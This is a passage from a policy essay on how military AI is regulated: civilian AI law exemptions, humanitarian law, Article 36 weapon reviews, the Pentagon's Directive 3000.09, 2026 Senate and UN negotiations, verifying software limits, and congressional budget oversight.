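Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would have been one safeguard, but a company's veto is a poor substitute for law. Voters didn't choose the company, and it can reverse its policy, as Google did. Better safeguards would include records that the government can't delete, access for judges and opposition legislators, and approval by several officials before any domestic use. Developers could also train military models to refuse clearly illegal orders. The Washington appeals court counted built-in restrictions against the supplier, so the Pentagon would have to write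 such refusals into its own requirements.

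## Which rules bind state-funded military AI

The rules for military AI differ greatly in legal force. A binding law creates duties that a court can enforce or another state can invoke. A national policy instructs a government's own officials, and that government can change it on its own. A political declaration is a public promise, and a government that breaks it risks embarrassment but no legal penalty.

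| Rule | Kind | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Spending laws | Binding law | Funding |
| Civilian AI laws | Binding law with defence exemptions | Development, sale and use of civilian versions |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Binding treaty | Development and purchase |
| Humanitarian law on attacks | Binding law | Use |
| US Directive 3000.09 | National policy | Development, fielding and use |
| UN resolutions and REAIM texts on military AI | Political declarations | All stages |

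Most of the binding rules cover weapons or budgets in general. The rules governments have written specifically for military AI are nearly all policies or declarations.

### Defence exemptions in civilian AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI developed and used "only for national defence or national security purposes" (in translation), as specified by presidential decree. The Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2024 treaty on human rights and democracy, has the broadest exemption of the three: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

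Suppose a company builds a language model with a science ministry's money and sells it to hospitals, and an army later fine-tunes a copy to rank possible targets. The EU AI Act would still regulate the hospital version but exempt the army's. The exemption applies "with or without modification", so it would cover the army's copy even if the army had not changed it. If the police then used the army's version, the law would apply again.

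The Korean wording is less clear, because a model with civilian origins was not developed only for defence. On a strict reading, the army's copy of such a model would never qualify for the exemption. The decree determines which systems are exempt, so it matters more than the model's history. The Council of Europe's text doesn't require an exclusively military purpose, so a government could argue that the text excludes the whole of a project shared by a hospital and a defence ministry.

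Civilian law still gives the army some useful information about the models it buys. In the EU, companies that sell general-purpose models have to write technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, and a military buyer can read both. But if the army fine-tunes a model, the AI Act doesn't require it to test the new version, keep records of the model's recommendations or tell anyone that the model exists.

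There are decent reasons for the exemptions. Civilian regulators lack security clearances and military expertise, and EU countries have kept control over their own national security. The AI Act's preamble also calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. This argument is less convincing because international law has no rules for the stage between downloading a model and attacking someone with its help.

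### What humanitarian law requires

International humanitarian law governs how the parties to a conflict fight. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). These core duties are customary law, so they bind every state, including those that never signed the relevant treaties. They apply whether or not an officer used AI to plan an attack.

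Proportionality is the hardest of these duties to automate. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an enemy radio mast stands beside a clinic. A program can estimate how many people are in the clinic, but the value of destroying the mast depends on what the commander plans to do the next day, and cameras can't measure whether the harm is "excessive".

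Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Faster software arguably makes this duty more demanding, because a commander who uses the time it saves to launch more strikes will find it harder to argue that there was no time to check.

Who is responsible after a mistake is less settled. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Criminal law usually requires intent or something close to it, so an officer who honestly trusted a bad recommendation may have committed no war crime. The state remains responsible for unlawful attacks by its forces, but victims rarely have a court where they can bring a claim against it.

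### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a legal review before a weapon reaches the battlefield. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Russia, China and both Koreas, but not the United States or Israel. The Pentagon still reviews its weapons under its own policy.

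The article doesn't specify who should carry out the review or how, or require the state to publish the result. No international body checks the reviews, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure.

Software updates make it hard to say when a weapon is "new". A weapon with an updated target recogniser may look the same to a procurement office but attack different things. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat it as a familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can. A sensible rule would require a new review whenever an update changes what the weapon can attack, or where or how it does so, but not for every bug fix.

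The Pentagon is speeding up reviews of counter-drone equipment. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September gives lawyers about ten days once they have the necessary information, and it exempts systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The armed services will also share completed reviews, according to the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Sharing saves time and loses little if two services use the same system in the same way. Ten days should be enough to review a jammer, but it is very short for software that decides which aircraft are hostile, unless testers have already done their work.

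Decision-support systems may escape review because they don't fire anything. An official can classify a target-ranking program as a planning aid, which Article 36 doesn't mention. Lawyers who want such programs reviewed answer that the article covers a "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, and that a new way of choosing targets is a method.

A program that displays radar data on a map needs no weapons review. A program that sends coordinates to an artillery battery when an officer clicks is plainly part of a weapon and does need one. The disputed case is a program that ranks buildings as targets. It should be reviewed too, because its purpose is to influence which buildings an army destroys. A weather forecast can also change an attack, but it doesn't recommend a target.

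### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service dates it to November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

The central requirement of DoD Directive 3000.09 is that weapon designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also sets rules for testing and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI rules. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

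The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. What counts as "appropriate" judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive treats a drone sent to destroy one particular radar as semi-autonomous, so it normally needs no senior review. If an operator sends the same drone to search an area and attack any radar it finds, the directive treats it as autonomous and requires that review. The difference may be a single software setting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions.

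Software that only recommends targets is outside the directive's review process. The directive also has no testing protocols specific to AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. For AI in general, the Pentagon relies on six tenets of "responsible AI" from 2021, which are weaker than a directive. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review, told KJZZ.

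The GAO asked officials from ten AI projects about those tenets. Most had taken at least first steps to follow them, but four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people but had only three in February 2026. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate a reliable rate for the whole department, but they show that officials can ignore the tenets without stopping a project.

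### The Senate exchange and what followed

At a hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". She asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, if the department had formally reviewed whether its rules were keeping up with the growth of its drone group, DAWG.

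Michael didn't say whether there had been such a review. He agreed that the directive needs updating and said the department's policy office would lead the work, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript (2026). He wanted the rules to reflect different levels of risk and to change more often. His examples were mine clearance and a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch.

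Those examples make a good case for flexible rules on defensive machines, since 90 seconds leaves a person little time to decide and the target is a missile. They are a poor guide to rules for attack drones, which may have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

Michael also told the senators that seven AI companies had accepted "all lawful use cases" for their products. This makes the directive more important, because if suppliers set no limits, only the law and the department's own policies restrict how the department uses their models. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, agreed that companies shouldn't write the rules but said Congress should. She has introduced a bill that would keep people involved in life-and-death decisions and in any nuclear launch, and would forbid domestic surveillance with AI.

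On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) doesn't specify whether the update should tighten or loosen the rules. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", for rigorous testing, and for contracts that prevent any company from disabling a system the armed forces depend on.

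A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect people if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that he also asked about the risks of targeting recommendations from decision-support systems and whether DAWG had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

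The deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive had appeared publicly by 5 December, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. An unpublished revision is possible, because the president's memorandum also provides for a classified annex and the Pentagon has quietly changed related rules before.

In April the Pentagon approved a new doctrine on choosing targets but didn't publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a story by Bloomberg reporters who saw the document, quotes its vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that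 the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, whose new chapter is about the future.

Officials can have a directive "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without Congress, a specialist told Small Wars Journal. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to prevent this by putting the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Its draft defence bill, finished in June, would apply to military AI as well as autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. "Appropriate" would remain vague, but a defence secretary could no longer remove the requirement.

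Section 1061, a narrower legislative text reproduced by AGORA, gives the secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees of any waiver under the directive and explain the reasons. It also covers any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid the requirement by renumbering the policy.

### Talks in Geneva and New York

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

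From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on possible elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it should be binding. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Consensus means only that nobody objected, so it doesn't show that 128 governments want a treaty.

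A better measure of support is the number of states that say they are ready to negotiate from the group's text. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, that number rose from 42 in September 2025 to over 70 by August 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025, 2026).

The parties then met for a review conference that ran from 16 November until before dawn on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats said Russian objections to the procedure had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, the Greek site InfoCom reported.

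The compromise gives the experts two more years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts can now draft an agreement instead of a list of elements, which is progress, but the countries that blocked a binding mandate in November can block a binding treaty in 2028.

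The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. A year earlier, 156 states had voted for a similar resolution and five had voted against it, including the United States and Russia.

In December 2024 the Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. The vote was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, and Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution affirms that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, so it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It creates no new duties and no inspections.

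The same two countries started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration. South Korea did, but the United States and China did not. The United States, which spends more on its armed forces than any other country, had endorsed the previous summit's text in Seoul in 2024.

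The four governments object to different things. The United States and Russia maintain that existing humanitarian law is enough. China has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but it defines the forbidden weapons so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. One of its conditions, for example, is that nobody can switch the machine off. South Korea promotes voluntary principles, and in 2023 it joined an American-led proposal in Geneva that built on existing law.

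Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the UN convention, as other governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia couldn't then veto strict rules. But the United States, Russia, China and South Korea stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one. Such a treaty might still make the weapons less respectable and harder to sell, but it wouldn't bind the most important armies.

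### Checking limits on software

Nuclear treaties were easier to verify because missiles are large, expensive and slow to build. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. Satellites could monitor the silos, and inspectors could visit bases and count the weapons.

Compliance with a rule that drones may not attack without human approval may depend on a few lines of code. An army could show inspectors one version of the code and install another later that day. Inspectors who read the code might learn how to defeat the weapon, so few armies would let them. Even with full access, inspectors couldn't be sure how a neural network would behave in unfamiliar conditions.

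Digital fingerprints could help inspectors check which software a drone runs. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a program, and almost any change to the program changes the code. Inspectors could compare the fingerprint of an approved version with those on randomly chosen drones without reading the program. If 50 of an army's 1,000 drones carried forbidden software, checking 45 at random would give about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. But the check works only if the drone reports its software accurately, and the software could be changed the next day. Someone also has to establish that the approved version complies with the rule.

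Other evidence is easier to inspect, though it reveals less about the software.

Budgets can reveal a large build-up, but not whether a drone needs permission to attack. A state can also easily hide a software project in a secret or civilian budget.

Computing centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. Inspectors could count the processors and perhaps monitor very long training runs. This would help enforce a limit on large models but do little about small recognition models, which need far less computing power. Inspectors also couldn't tell from outside whether a centre was training a model for a hospital or an army.

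Deployed weapons can be counted, photographed and sometimes recovered from a battlefield. A missing radio receiver shows that a drone can't receive an operator's approval in flight. Finding a receiver is much weaker evidence that the drone needs such approval, because the operator may not have to use it.

Test records are the most promising of these. A government could disclose how many trials it ran, under what conditions and with what failure rate, while keeping the design secret. But it could invent the results, so foreign rivals would have good reason to be suspicious. Its own auditors could detect this more easily, because they can compare the records with test-range bookings, invoices and testimony from the testers. Test records are therefore more useful for domestic oversight than for a treaty between rivals.

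### What legislatures can do with money

A legislature can act before a weapon exists and needs no foreign government's consent. South Korea's National Assembly, for example, cut the budget for the border guard system after every system tested had defects, although no treaty or AI law required the cut.

The US Congress can attach similar conditions, but only to money that it examines. House appropriators called the Pentagon's plan to fund much of its modernisation through a separate reconciliation bill "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady funding, not "one-time infusions of cash alone". Both committees were defending good budgeting and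 their own powers more than AI safety. But annual funding also helps safety, because the Pentagon must answer questions each year about the previous year's results.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command gives Congress another opportunity to set rules. The president can create the command without a new law and has to notify Congress within 60 days. But its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Congress could grant those powers in exchange for independent testing and regular reports.

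The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is less carefully designed. It would create a similar command with a separate budget line, which would make spending easier to follow. But it would also give the command authority over operational testing, so the officers who want a weapon in service would help judge whether it works.

The incoming Democratic majorities have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon's contracts and investments, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Hearings can embarrass officials, but officials would find conditions on funding harder to ignore. For example, Congress could bar the Pentagon from spending money to field an autonomous weapon until the independent test office has reported on the version soldiers will receive. The office would first need enough staff to write these reports.
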